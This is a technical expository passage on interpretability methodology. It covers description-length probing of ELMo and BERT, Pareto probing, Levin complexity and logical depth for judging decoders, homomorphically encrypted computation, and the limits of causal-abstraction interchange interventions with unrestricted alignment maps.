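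A probe on ELMo's layer 0 word embeddings predicts random tags more accurately than real ones. The real tags depend on context, which the embeddings leave out, whereas the probe can get nearly all the random tags right by memorising words. But memorising them takes a lot of information, and the random tags take 267 kilobits compared with 163 for the real ones. Accuracy alone would suggest that the embeddings encode the random tags better, because it measures only how well the finished probe performs and omits how much information the probe needed from the labels.

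The variational training method also removes units that save fewer bits than it takes to describe them, so the units that remain show what the bits are used for. For the real tags in layer 1, it shrank the decoder's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35. For the random tags, it kept 272 and 260.

The ordering stayed the same when Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, the random tags had higher accuracy in eight of the settings but a longer codelength in all ten. Codelength also ranked layers 1 and 2 consistently across five random seeds, whereas accuracy ranked layer 1 higher with one seed and layer 2 higher with another. But the size of the gap between real and random tags was less stable. The online codelength of the random tags in layer 1 ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, depending on the probe.

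Codelengths still need to be compared with an untrained baseline, because an untrained network can shorten the code too. In a second experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the variational codelength was 483 kilobits from the embeddings, 273 from the first random layer and 209 from the first trained layer. The random layer therefore achieved about three quarters of the trained layer's reduction. It gives the probe access to neighbouring words, which helps even if the network hasn't been trained to use them.

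The variational and online codes mostly agreed, which surprised Voita and Titov because Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier had reported in 2018 that variational codes compressed image labels very poorly compared with online codes. The two codes sometimes disagreed on small differences. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while the online code was clearly shorter (55 against 65). The codes also disagreed about whether layer 1 or layer 2 was better for recognising named entities, so a gap of a few per cent in one code is weak evidence about a network.

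### Showing the whole trade-off

A codelength adds the bits needed to describe the probe to the bits needed to correct its errors, so very different probes can have the same total. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) instead train many probes on the same activations and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto optimal probes form a frontier. An investigator compares networks by comparing their frontiers. The Pareto hypervolume summarizes a frontier as the area under it, up to a fixed limit on complexity, but Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting this number without the frontier.

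They argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough alone. The most accurate possible probe, as Pimentel had already argued, reveals nothing about the network. Rewarding simplicity alone has an equally odd result, because the best representation is then a one-hot code, a list with one entry per word in the vocabulary. A very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which a one-hot code provides directly. For English parts of speech, looking up each word's tag in a dictionary gives the right answer 86% of the time.

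They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values and reflects its overall size. For probes of any kind, they shuffled the labels and measured how accurately the probe could memorise them. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, this test could give the same word different labels in different places, and it scored the probe on the training set, so it measured memorisation directly.

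When Pimentel and colleagues tested part-of-speech tagging and measured complexity by nuclear norm, one-hot codes and fastText's fixed word vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. They attributed this to the task being too easy and switched to recovering the whole grammatical tree of a sentence. On English trees, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

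A codelength gives equal weight to each bit used to describe the probe and each bit used to correct its errors. The corrections take more bits as Alice sends more labels, while the description of a fixed probe stays the same length, so accuracy matters more in larger datasets. With a frontier, readers can choose the weighting themselves, but two frontiers may cross, and then neither network is better overall.

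### What the codelength depends on

The number of bits needed to describe a probe depends on the prior. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes, the same model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another. For example, one probe might need a single weight of 5 and another might need three weights of 1, with each weight specified to within about 0.1. The table gives the number of bits for each probe under two bell-curve priors centred on 0.

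| Probe | Prior with standard deviation 1 | Prior with standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 5 | 20.6 bits | 6.1 bits |
| Three weights of 1 | 10.0 bits | 17.8 bits |

Changing the prior can reverse which probe needs fewer bits. Pimentel and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, because an investigator can always "hack" the prior to favour the probes she likes. Fixing the prior before looking at the results prevents deliberate hacking, but doesn't make one prior more correct than another.

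The online code has no explicit prior, but the probe's architecture, starting weights and training procedure serve the same purpose. Whatever Alice and Bob agree on beforehand adds no bits to the message. If they agreed on an architecture with a built-in XOR circuit, Alice could send the parity of the copying network's inputs in very few bits.

The family of permitted probes has a similar effect. With a linear probe on the copying layer, a two-part code for the parity of all 256 inputs takes at least 256 bits, no fewer than the uniform code. If the probe is instead one of the 512 decoders that XOR some of the bits and optionally flip the result, Alice can name the right one in 9 bits, and the labels need no further bits. The codelength falls from at least 256 bits to 9, even though the layer is the same and the decoder does all of the parity computation.

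The amount of data can also change which representation ranks higher. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, compare two representations on a parity task. One is the raw input bits, and the other is a single unit that usually holds the right answer but is sometimes wrong at random. The noisy answer is better with little data, but the raw bits are better with plenty.

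This problem is serious for the copying network. Suppose a later layer gives the right parity 90% of the time. Correcting its errors takes 0.47 bits per label, even if describing its probe takes none. The total is less than the 9 bits needed to name the XOR decoder when there are fewer than 20 labels, but it reaches 120 bits for all 256. The copying layer then has a far shorter codelength than the later layer, where the network has already computed most of the answer. Ranking the two layers by codelength would therefore put them in the wrong order for anyone asking where the network computes parity.

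Whitney and colleagues found a similar reversal in ELMo, on the same part-of-speech task. With 461 examples, the codelength from layer 0 was about 12% shorter than from layer 1, but with 474,838 examples, the codelength from layer 1 was 43% shorter. They also point out that these measures always rank the representations, even when none is yet good enough to solve the task.

Their remedy is to choose a tolerance ε, the average loss at which the task counts as solved, and to add up only the loss above it:

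surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples. Once the loss has dropped below ε for good, more data doesn't change the sum. If the data run out first, the method reports only a lower bound. With ε = 0.1 and 461 examples, it gave lower bounds for all three ELMo layers and declined to rank them. With the full dataset it gave 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, but still only a lower bound, of 40,883, for layer 0.

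The tolerance defines when the probe has solved the task, but not how much of the solution came from the network. No threshold in bits can settle whether a layer did a computation, because the total depends on choices unrelated to the layer. A difference between two codelengths is easier to interpret if everything else is the same. For example, with the same probe, prior and labels, the codelength is 78 kilobits shorter for ELMo's first layer than for its word embeddings. An investigator can also compare a layer with the network's full input, which would have shown that the copying layer doesn't shorten the codelength.

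### Codelengths in recent work

Researchers still use Voita and Titov's method largely unchanged. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to study gender in language models because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies an online code to Chronos, a time series model, and sets a useful standard for the control task: a selective probe should compress the real labels, but need about as many bits as the uniform code, or more, for the random ones. Voita and Titov's own probe would not meet this standard. It compressed the random tags in layer 1 about elevenfold, which was possible because each word keeps the same random tag wherever it appears, so the probe can learn the pairings.

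In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) use an MDL probe to judge explanations that mark the words behind a model's answer. They measure how easily the probe can predict from the marks whether the model relied on the text it was given or on what it learned in training.

Other researchers have moved from pricing probes to pricing whatever turns a trained network into a working system. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, want to know whether fine-tuning, a further round of training on a specific task, teaches a model something new or brings out an ability it already had. They let the whole model take the place of the probe in the online code. From its codelength they subtract the bits that the same number of new labels would cost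 under the final model:

excess description length = Σ [loss on example i before training on it − final test loss].

The excess that remains measures how much the model learned that also helps on new examples. If every label is random and independent of the others, the expected excess is zero, because memorising the training labels doesn't help with new ones. Donoway and colleagues stress that the result depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons are fair only if the algorithm stays fixed.

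Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, come closest to measuring the network's share. Their team includes both Titov and Pimentel. They define the complexity C(T_δ) of a task T as the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on it. The information that a network with weights θ contains about the task is then

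I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that may use the network. This is Aaronson's comparison with and without the waterfall, with program length in place of computing resources.

In the experiments, a 4,358-bit program raised the language model Olmo3-32B's score on grade-school mathematics problems to 72.2%. Before adaptation, none of the models tested exceeded 29.6%. Compressed examples or weights made up most of the program's length, which excluded the code of standard Python libraries. Short programs did not solve the problems by themselves, since the same methods reached at most 1.1% with a randomly weighted version of the smaller Olmo3-7B, compared with 67.6% after that model's first stage of training.

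Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not calculate the network's share, however. The first term in the formula requires the shortest program that solves such problems without a pretrained model, which nobody knows. They have only an upper bound on the second term, since a shorter program may exist. They also found no principled length below which an adaptation counts as superficial, so they report the whole curve of score against program length, much as Pareto probing does.

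Description length can also measure an explanation of the network itself. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applied this approach to sparse autoencoders, and Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues develop it for explanations in general in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026). They count both the length of the explanation and the bits needed to correct it until it matches the network. Since the investigator has the network and can check any explanation exactly, they set a limit on the permitted error and look for the shortest explanation within it, rather than simply minimising the sum of the two. They concede that an explanation's length depends on the reader's goals, background and computing ability, so the problem of the prior remains.

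Their condition on errors is stricter than a probe's. The explanation must let a reader reconstruct what each component does, not only the network's final output. For the copying layer, "each unit copies one bit" meets this condition exactly. "The layer computes parity" is about as short, but a reader who knows only the parity of the input cannot work out the eight activations. The reader lacks seven bits for every input, and counting those bits makes the false explanation much longer than the true one.

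## Short decoders that compute a great deal

A decoder's codelength is the number of bits needed to write it down, but a short program can run for a very long time. For example, a wooden chessboard with pieces on it only stores a position. A decoder could read that position, search every line of legal moves to the end of the game, and output a move that secures the best possible result. This program contains only the rules of chess and the instructions for the search, so it might take only 10,000 bits. If we judged the decoder by its length, we would conclude that the board plays perfect chess, even though the decoder does the whole search.

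Aaronson roughly estimates that the search would take 10⁶⁰ steps, so a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 3 × 10³⁴ years. The decoder is still short, however. If a position offers about 30 legal moves, naming one takes about 5 bits, so once there are more than about 2,000 positions, the program is shorter than a list of the moves for those positions.

A decoder can also be long and compute almost nothing. Suppose a network works out good moves itself but stores its results in 2,000 units in a scrambled order. Specifying the right order takes log₂(2000!) bits, or about 19,000. This decoder is nearly twice as long as the search program, although it only reorders numbers. Similarly, Wolpert and Korbel sketch a proof that one universal system can be read as carrying out infinitely many computations. Each reading fixes the part of the starting state that holds the program.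 The map is therefore at least as long as the program, but the system still has to run the program.

*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* proposes choosing between rival interpretations of a system by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces them. This works for the board, because "it stores a position" needs a shorter map than "it plays perfect chess". But any cut-off on length that allows the scrambled network also allows the chess-playing board. A program's length also puts no useful limit on how much it computes. *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) finds that the running time of shortest programs grows faster than any computable function.

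### Ten bits for a parity function

The chess decoder is slow, but the XOR decoder for the copying network is both short and fast, and it still does all the computation. If the network has ten input bits instead of eight, a full table of their parity needs 1,024 bits, one for each possible input. If it is agreed in advance that the decoder computes the parity of some subset of the inputs, ten bits are enough to specify which of the 1,024 subsets it uses. The decoder then performs all nine XOR operations needed to compute the parity of the ten bits.

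The right candidate is also easy to find. Any wrong parity function agrees with the right one on exactly half of the inputs, so each random labelled example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. After 17 examples, the chance that any wrong one is left is below 1%. An investigator can find the remaining candidate by solving a set of linear equations, and it will be correct on every input she hasn't seen. Aaronson describes the general result, which Leslie Valiant proved in 1984, that the number of examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The number of bits needed to name a candidate grows in the same way.

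### Adding the running time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a cost that includes time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it, for a string x, as

Kt(x) = min (|p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉),

where the minimum is over all programs p that output x within t steps, |p| is the program's length in bits, and the brackets mean rounding up. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) credits the measure to a 1984 paper by Levin. We can price a decoder the same way, by adding its length to the logarithm of its running time.

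The logarithm comes from the time needed to find a program by blind search. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) describes Levin's universal search, which runs all programs in parallel to find ones that are short and fast. If shorter programs get a larger share of the time, the search completes a program of length |p| and running time t after roughly 2^|p| × t steps. Levin complexity is the logarithm of that step count, so one extra bit of length increases it as much as doubling the running time does.

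This measure gives far too little weight to the chess decoder's running time. Its 10⁶⁰ steps add only 200 bits, for a total of 10,200, while the decoder that unscrambles 2,000 units still scores about 19,000. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out that Levin's measure is one of a continuum that weight length and running time differently. For the chess search to score higher than the unscrambling, we would have to add over 48 bits for each doubling of running time, and there is no reason in the problem to choose that number.

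A fixed time limit is simpler. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) sets out such a measure, which Finzi and colleagues introduced as part of their work on epiplexity, the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data:

MDL_T(D) = min over P in 𝒫_T of {ℓ(P) + E[−log₂ p_P(D)]}.

Here 𝒫_T contains only the programs that meet the time limit T, ℓ(P) is a program's length, and the last term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data D with that program. Any realistic limit excludes the chess search but not the parity decoder, which needs only nine XOR operations. Levin's measure doesn't help either, because it is 14 bits for the parity decoder and 1,024 bits for the table.

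### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, wanted to measure the work behind an object rather than the length of its description. *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains logical depth as the amount of computation needed to produce an object from a nearly minimal description. For the exact definition, Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, imagines giving a universal computer a random string of bits as its program. Let P(x) be the probability that it outputs x and halts, and P_t(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

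P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b).

With b = 10, for example, programs that finish within t steps account for less than 1/1,024 of the probability of x. Random strings are shallow because the best way to produce one is to print it, which is fast. A long row of zeros is also shallow because a short loop produces it quickly.

A complete list of the best move in every chess position is probably deep, although the list of positions itself is shallow. The search program describes the list of moves in 10,000 bits but takes an enormous time to produce it. Nobody knows a short program that is much faster, though nobody has proved that none exists. Bennett has the same reservation about the second million digits of π.

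Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. This helps us work out where a long computation happened. The board stores shallow positions, so if deep answers come out, the decoder must have done the long computation or contained its results. If a short, fast decoder reads deep answers from a system's states, the long computation took place before decoding, either in the system or, as with van Glabbeek's endless tape, in whatever prepared it.

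The argument works only for a long list of answers to a hard task. A single chess move is shallow because it takes only a few bits to write down. The 1,024 parity answers are also shallow, because a short loop produces them quickly. Depth therefore can't show whether the network or the decoder computed them, but the raw-input baseline still can.

### Computing on encrypted data

In the cases so far, a short decoder made a system seem to compute more than it did. We can also underestimate a system that has done the computation if its states look like noise, as they can with fully homomorphic encryption. In an example from American Scientist (2012), Bob adds up Alice's encrypted numbers without learning any of them, and Alice decrypts the total with her key. Craig Gentry made the breakthrough in this kind of encryption in 2009, when he was a graduate student at Stanford.

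In a toy version, the key is a secret odd number, say 5. To encrypt a bit, we take a multiple of 5 and add a small even number for 0 or a small odd number for 1. To decrypt, we divide by 5 and read the bit as 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. Adding two encrypted bits gives an encryption of their XOR, and multiplying them gives an encryption of their AND, as long as the sum or product of the small numbers stays below 5. For example, if we encrypt 0 as 15 and 1 as 36, the sum is 51, whose remainder is 1, and the product is 540, whose remainder is 0. Someone without the key can do both calculations without knowing the bits. Real schemes use much larger numbers and have ways to keep the remainders small.

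Suppose a machine runs a long computation under a secure encryption scheme, and decryption takes a 10,000-bit program, a 256-bit key and a million steps. With the key, the decoder is short and fast, and its Levin cost is 10,276 bits. Without it, a decoder could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys and check each one. This decoder is 256 bits shorter but takes 2²⁵⁶ times as long, so its Levin cost is also 10,276 bits. Levin cost therefore doesn't distinguish a decoder that anyone with the key can run from one that nobody could ever run.

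A probe trained on the encrypted states would do no better than chance. Aaronson explains why in a discussion of pseudorandom functions. A short secret seed determines each function, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a random one. An efficient learner that could predict the function from examples would provide such a test, contradicting the assumption that none exists. A short, correct hypothesis exists, but no feasible amount of training would find it.

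The two ways of sending labels from the previous section give very different code lengths here. Suppose Alice has a million yes-or-no labels, half of them yes. With a two-part code, she can send the decryption program and the key in 10,256 bits, and Bob can then work out every label. With an online code, Bob's probe never learns to predict the labels, so sending them takes about a million bits. A two-part code measures the best decoder that exists, provided Alice knows it, whereas an online code measures what a particular training procedure can find. The formula in *Compositional Objectives* also measures the best decoder that exists, because its minimum covers every program within the time limit, including the one with the key written into it.

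We are assuming that nobody can find the key. Many schemes rely on the difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from linear equations that contain small errors. The parity equations above were easy to solve only because they had no errors. Aaronson has warned that a quantum algorithm that fully broke LWE would also break fully homomorphic encryption schemes, along with much else.

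### Existing and being findable

Homomorphic encryption raises the question of whether a machine played chess if its states decode to a chess game only with a key that nobody has. In his essay on complexity, Aaronson raised the implications of such encryption for the meaning of computations but left them for others to explore. He returned to the subject in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, with a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker in which a computer runs an encrypted simulation of a brain and the only key is in another galaxy. Aaronson asks whether the computer is producing consciousness. He tentatively suggests that a conscious system would have to keep amplifying microscopic events into permanent records, a criterion unrelated to decoding. An ordinary digital computer may not do this in the required way, whether or not its computation is encrypted.

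Aaronson's later post *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* discusses a variant by the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice wants to read encrypted emails without the key, so she uploads her mind, encrypts it with the public key and has the encrypted Alice read them. Even if the encrypted Alice learns what the emails say, getting that information out takes exponential time. Aaronson concludes that from the outside only an ordinary computation has happened, and that anything further belongs to the philosophy of mind. By his test from the waterfall argument, too, a device helps only if someone can read out the result efficiently.

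Vanessa Kosoy goes further in a comment on that post. In her theory, a program is running only if the physical history would have been different had the program's output been different, and an agent's knowledge determines what would have been different. Alice cannot predict how the computer's states depend on the encrypted program, so for her the program isn't running. On this view, two people with different knowledge can correctly disagree about whether the same machine ran the same program.

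jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues for the opposite conclusion. If the key is next to the computer, encryption is just another layer of software, and the computation inside is as real as any other. Moving the key a centimetre away changes nothing, and neither does repeating this until the key is a light year away. Destroying it there shouldn't affect the computer either, because no signal could arrive in time. The computation is therefore still there, although no efficient procedure can identify it from the physical state. In a comment, Adele Lopez suggests leaving consciousness out and considering a simulated robot that has sensors and draws conclusions from them. Many maps would fit it, and she would choose between them by their Kolmogorov complexity.

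*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) also holds that the relevant computation must belong to the system itself, and that theory only helps to identify it. This seems the better position for claims about neural networks, because an investigator wants to know what the machine did, and losing a key afterward doesn't change that. Kosoy's position makes more sense for her own question of what an agent should expect to experience.

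But if a decoder only has to exist, the waterfall problem returns. Bennett notes that if x is a deep string and r is a random string of the same length, then r and y = r XOR x are each almost certainly shallow, but together they are deep because x can be recovered from them. An analyst can exploit this with any random string y. She works out the answers x herself, computes r = y XOR x, and claims that r is the key to y. All the work is in her key, which is as long as the answers. A genuine 256-bit key is too short to hold a million answers, so a limit on the decoder's length excludes her key and admits the genuine one. A time limit excludes the chess search.

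Two short keys can decode the same run as different computations. Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, use a simplified, insecure scheme in which one encrypted text has two meanings under two keys. The toy scheme has the same property. With the key 7 instead of 5, the numbers 15 and 36 both decrypt to 1, their sum decrypts to 0 and their product to 1, which are the correct XOR and AND of those bits. Wegloop and Vach argue that the same run would have to produce two different experiences, and conclude that no computer can simulate consciousness. However, the machine can be credited with both computations without contradiction. Each number has a remainder for 5 and a remainder for 7, and the arithmetic updates both, so the machine performs two computations at once. Wegloop and Vach consider a reply of this kind, but object that ordinary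 physical processes would then produce a great many experiences. That objection is much weaker if the decoders have to be short and fast.

What an investigator can show still depends on whether a decoder can be found, even in networks that nobody has encrypted. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) present homomorphic encryption as an extreme case of a problem they found in ordinary training. They trained a small network to report one easy, linear feature of its input and one hard, non-linear feature, and it learned both perfectly. In the layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one only about 5%. Someone who looked only for the largest patterns in the activations would miss the hard feature, although the network's final layer read both features linearly.

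The table compares the decoders, using the lengths assumed above. For parity, the lengths include only the look-up table or the choice of inputs. Each look-up counts as one step.

| Decoder | Length in bits | Steps | Levin's cost in bits | Can an investigator find it? | Gain over the raw input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches all chess games from a stored position | 10,000 | 10⁶⁰ | 10,200 | Yes, but she cannot run it | None |
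| Looks up ten-bit parity in a full table | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | Yes | None |
| Computes ten-bit parity from named inputs | 10 | 9 | 14 | Yes, from about 17 examples | None |
| Decrypts the result with the key | 10,256 | 10⁶ | 10,276 | Only if she has the key | Yes, if the step limit is too low to repeat the computation |
| Decrypts the result by trying every key | 10,000 | 10⁸³ | 10,276 | Yes, but she cannot run it | Almost none, since it has ample time to repeat the computation |

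## Testing by intervention when the alignment map is unrestricted

A decoder that only reads activations can pick up information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher can change the activations partway through a run and let the later layers finish. Suppose she thinks a network adds numbers by carrying. She changes the activations that stand for the carry so that they encode 1 instead of 0, and the answer goes up by ten. The later layers must have responded to the change, because they produced the answer, not her decoder.

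*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, describes the hope behind intervention experiments: if changing a representation predictably changes the network's behaviour, the investigator has found how the network "truly" encodes the feature, which probes could never establish. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, distinguishes two lines of this work. One follows an effect, such as gender bias, through a network's layers. The other compares a network with an algorithm under matching interventions, so it is directly relevant to claims that the network implements the algorithm.

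The investigator has to translate twice, from activations to the algorithm's variable and then from the changed variable back to activations. The difficulty is that an unrestricted map can compute during both translations.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

Causal abstraction is the account on which a network implements an algorithm when interventions on the two have matching effects under a map between them. It treats both as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from earlier variables. To intervene on a variable, we override its rule with a fixed value and let everything after it run as usual. Geiger and colleagues state the condition as

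τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i that ω covers.

Here Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention, and Run gives the values of all the variables. The map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Without an intervention, the condition requires only that decoding the network's run gives the algorithm's run. Interventions extend the condition to states that no ordinary input would produce.

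Most experiments use interchange interventions, in which the investigator runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces one internal value with the value it takes on another input, the source. She then does the same to the algorithm and compares the outputs. In the earlier task, for example, the network judges whether two pairs, here two shapes and two faces, show the same relation. If the shapes match and the faces differ in the base, the right answer is "no". When she replaces the algorithm's variable for "the shapes match" with its value from a source in which the shapes differ, both pairs count as different and the algorithm outputs "yes". A network that implements the algorithm should also switch to "yes".

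To swap a variable's value, a researcher has to know where the network stores it. In the simplest case, called a constructive abstraction, each variable has its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues built a small network like this by hand. One unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). The two units are equal exactly when the two inputs match, so swapping the values of both units swaps the value of the variable.

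Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate units, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also notes, so the investigator needs an alignment map, φ, which re-describes a layer's activations as an equal number of new variables. It must be invertible, so that she can change one new variable and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a map from examples:

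1. The investigator chooses a layer, an algorithm, and how many new variables will stand for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. She draws a base and a source, makes the swap in the algorithm, and records its output as the target.
3. She runs the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and applies φ to both sets of activations.
4. In the base, she replaces the new variables under test with those from the source, applies the inverse of φ, and runs the rest of the network.
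5. She adjusts φ, but not the network's weights, to make the target output more likely, and repeats the process with many more pairs.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives the usual, linear version of the method, in which an orthogonal matrix picks out a small subspace of the activations for the algorithm's variable. The general definition does not require a linear map. *Parasite Features* (2026), for instance, defines an alignment map as any learned invertible function that exposes the network's hidden variables.

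Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of new pairs on which the network gives the target output. With two equally common outputs, guessing scores 50%. DAS uses the network's final output both to train the map and to score it. Correct outputs count as sufficient evidence, with no separate check that the swapped variables contain the value the algorithm assigns to them.

### A perfect score on the copying network

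With three input bits, the copying network's first layer copies the bits into units h₁, h₂ and h₃, and its later layers compute their parity. Suppose the investigator claims that the first layer already computes the parity and the later layers only pass it on. If she is right, replacing the parity variable's value with its value from a source input should always make the network output the source input's parity.

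She chooses this alignment map:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) → (h₁ XOR h₂ XOR h₃, h₂, h₃).

The map is invertible, because the XOR of the three new variables gives back h₁. She tests it with base 101 and source 100.

| | Activations | New variables |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Source | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Base after swapping the first new variable | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

The later layers receive 001 and output 1, which is the parity of the source. The output matches the source's parity for all 64 pairs of inputs, because converting back to activations always sets h₁ to the value that gives the three bits that parity, and the later layers then compute it. IIA is therefore 100%, even though the first layer has computed nothing.

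The map uses two XORs to find the source's parity and two more to choose h₁. The later layers use another two to recover the parity that the map put in. The false claim about the first layer looks correct because the network really does compute parity in its later layers. Without the map, swapping h₁ alone gives the predicted output for only half of the pairs.

The raw-input baseline still exposes the mistake. The investigator can apply the same map to the input bits, make the same swap, and feed the altered input to the network. Input 101 becomes 001, and the network again outputs 1. The raw input therefore also has an IIA of 100%, before any layer has processed it. In the final layer, one unit holds the parity, and she can swap that unit's value without any map.

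### Any algorithm, in any network that solves the task

The three-bit map was tailored to one false claim. Sutter and colleagues proved a much more general result, which rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images both qualify.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, and for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network give that output without a tie.
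4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map under which the network passes every interchange intervention. The swapped values must come from actual inputs or earlier swaps, as in DAS. The theorem allows a separate invertible map for each layer and puts no limit on what the maps compute.

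The second assumption is realistic for transformers. Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability one when the weights are random, and Nikolaou's later result, discussed above, extends this to training. The third can fail because some language models have tokens they can never rank first, but such tokens seem to be rare in practice. The fifth is necessary because the map has no effect on a run without a swap, so if the network gets such a run wrong, no map can make it match the algorithm.

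The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Only countably many activation patterns can arise from inputs and earlier swaps. The map turns each of these patterns into a set of new variables, any one of which identifies the whole pattern. In the three-bit network, it could turn 000 into (0, 0, 0) and 101 into (5, 5, 5). Each new variable then contains the entire input, so a decoder can compute any of the algorithm's variables from it.

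Suppose the base is 101, the source is 000, and the investigator swaps the first new variable. The result is the mixture (0, 5, 5). No input produces this mixture, so the map can convert it into any activations not already in use. Whoever builds the map can recover both the base and the source from the mixture, and so can work out what the algorithm would output after the swap. She then has the map convert the mixture into activations that make the later layers give that output.

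Two algorithms for parity show how much freedom this leaves. The first computes the parity in a single step and passes it on. The second computes M, the majority value of the three bits, and N, which is 1 if the majority and the parity differ, and then outputs M XOR N. Suppose that the later layers treat 0.01 as 0, and that the first new variable stands for the parity when testing the first algorithm and for M when testing the second. The source, 000, has parity 0, so the first algorithm predicts an output of 0 after the swap. The map can match this prediction by converting (0, 5, 5) into (0.01, 0, 0). The second algorithm predicts 1, because the source has M = 0 and the base has N = 1. The map can match that prediction by converting (0, 5, 5) into (0.01, 0, 1) instead. Both algorithms therefore pass with the same network and the same swap.

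The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist. Because the network is continuous, a small enough change to those activations does not change the output, so there are uncountably many suitable activations. There are only countably many mixtures, so each can be assigned its own activations. The spare unit in each layer preserves the full record of what has happened so far, so the same construction works for the next layer.

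This result goes further than Putnam's argument about the rock. It covers untried inputs, and it gives each of the algorithm's variables a separate component, as Chalmers required, though only after the re-description. But the map is in effect a table with an answer for every mixture. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting that needs perfect information about the network. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

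### Maps that an investigator can learn

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested which maps DAS could learn in practice. They compared the simplest kind, which only chose which units to swap, with linear maps and reversible neural networks, which are built so that the input can be recovered from the output.

Their first task was the one with two pairs of objects, each object given as four numbers. They trained networks with three layers of 16 units until they were more than 99% accurate, then tested three algorithms. The first checks whether each pair matches and compares the results. The second has a variable only for whether the first pair matches and does the rest in one step. The third copies the first object and does all the comparing in one step.

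With linear maps, IIA for the first two algorithms was substantially lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. An investigator might have concluded that the network uses these variables early and then merges them into its answer. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network uses the variables. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights. As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up.

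The algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50% IIA with every kind of map, no better than guessing. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so this result does not contradict it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1,280,000 swaps, its IIA never exceeded 55%, even on those swaps. Its IIA on the training swaps exceeded 99% when they used only 1,000. The reversible network could memorise the answers for 1,000 swaps but was probably too small to memorise them for 1,280,000.

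The activations may explain why this algorithm was harder. Among 1,280,000 inputs, no two produced the same activations, so information about the first object was still present. But in the first layer, the smallest distance between two activation patterns was about 0.0006 when the inputs agreed on both comparisons, and about 0.011 when they did not. The network had given very similar activations to inputs that differed only in ways irrelevant to the task, and the map had to separate them again.

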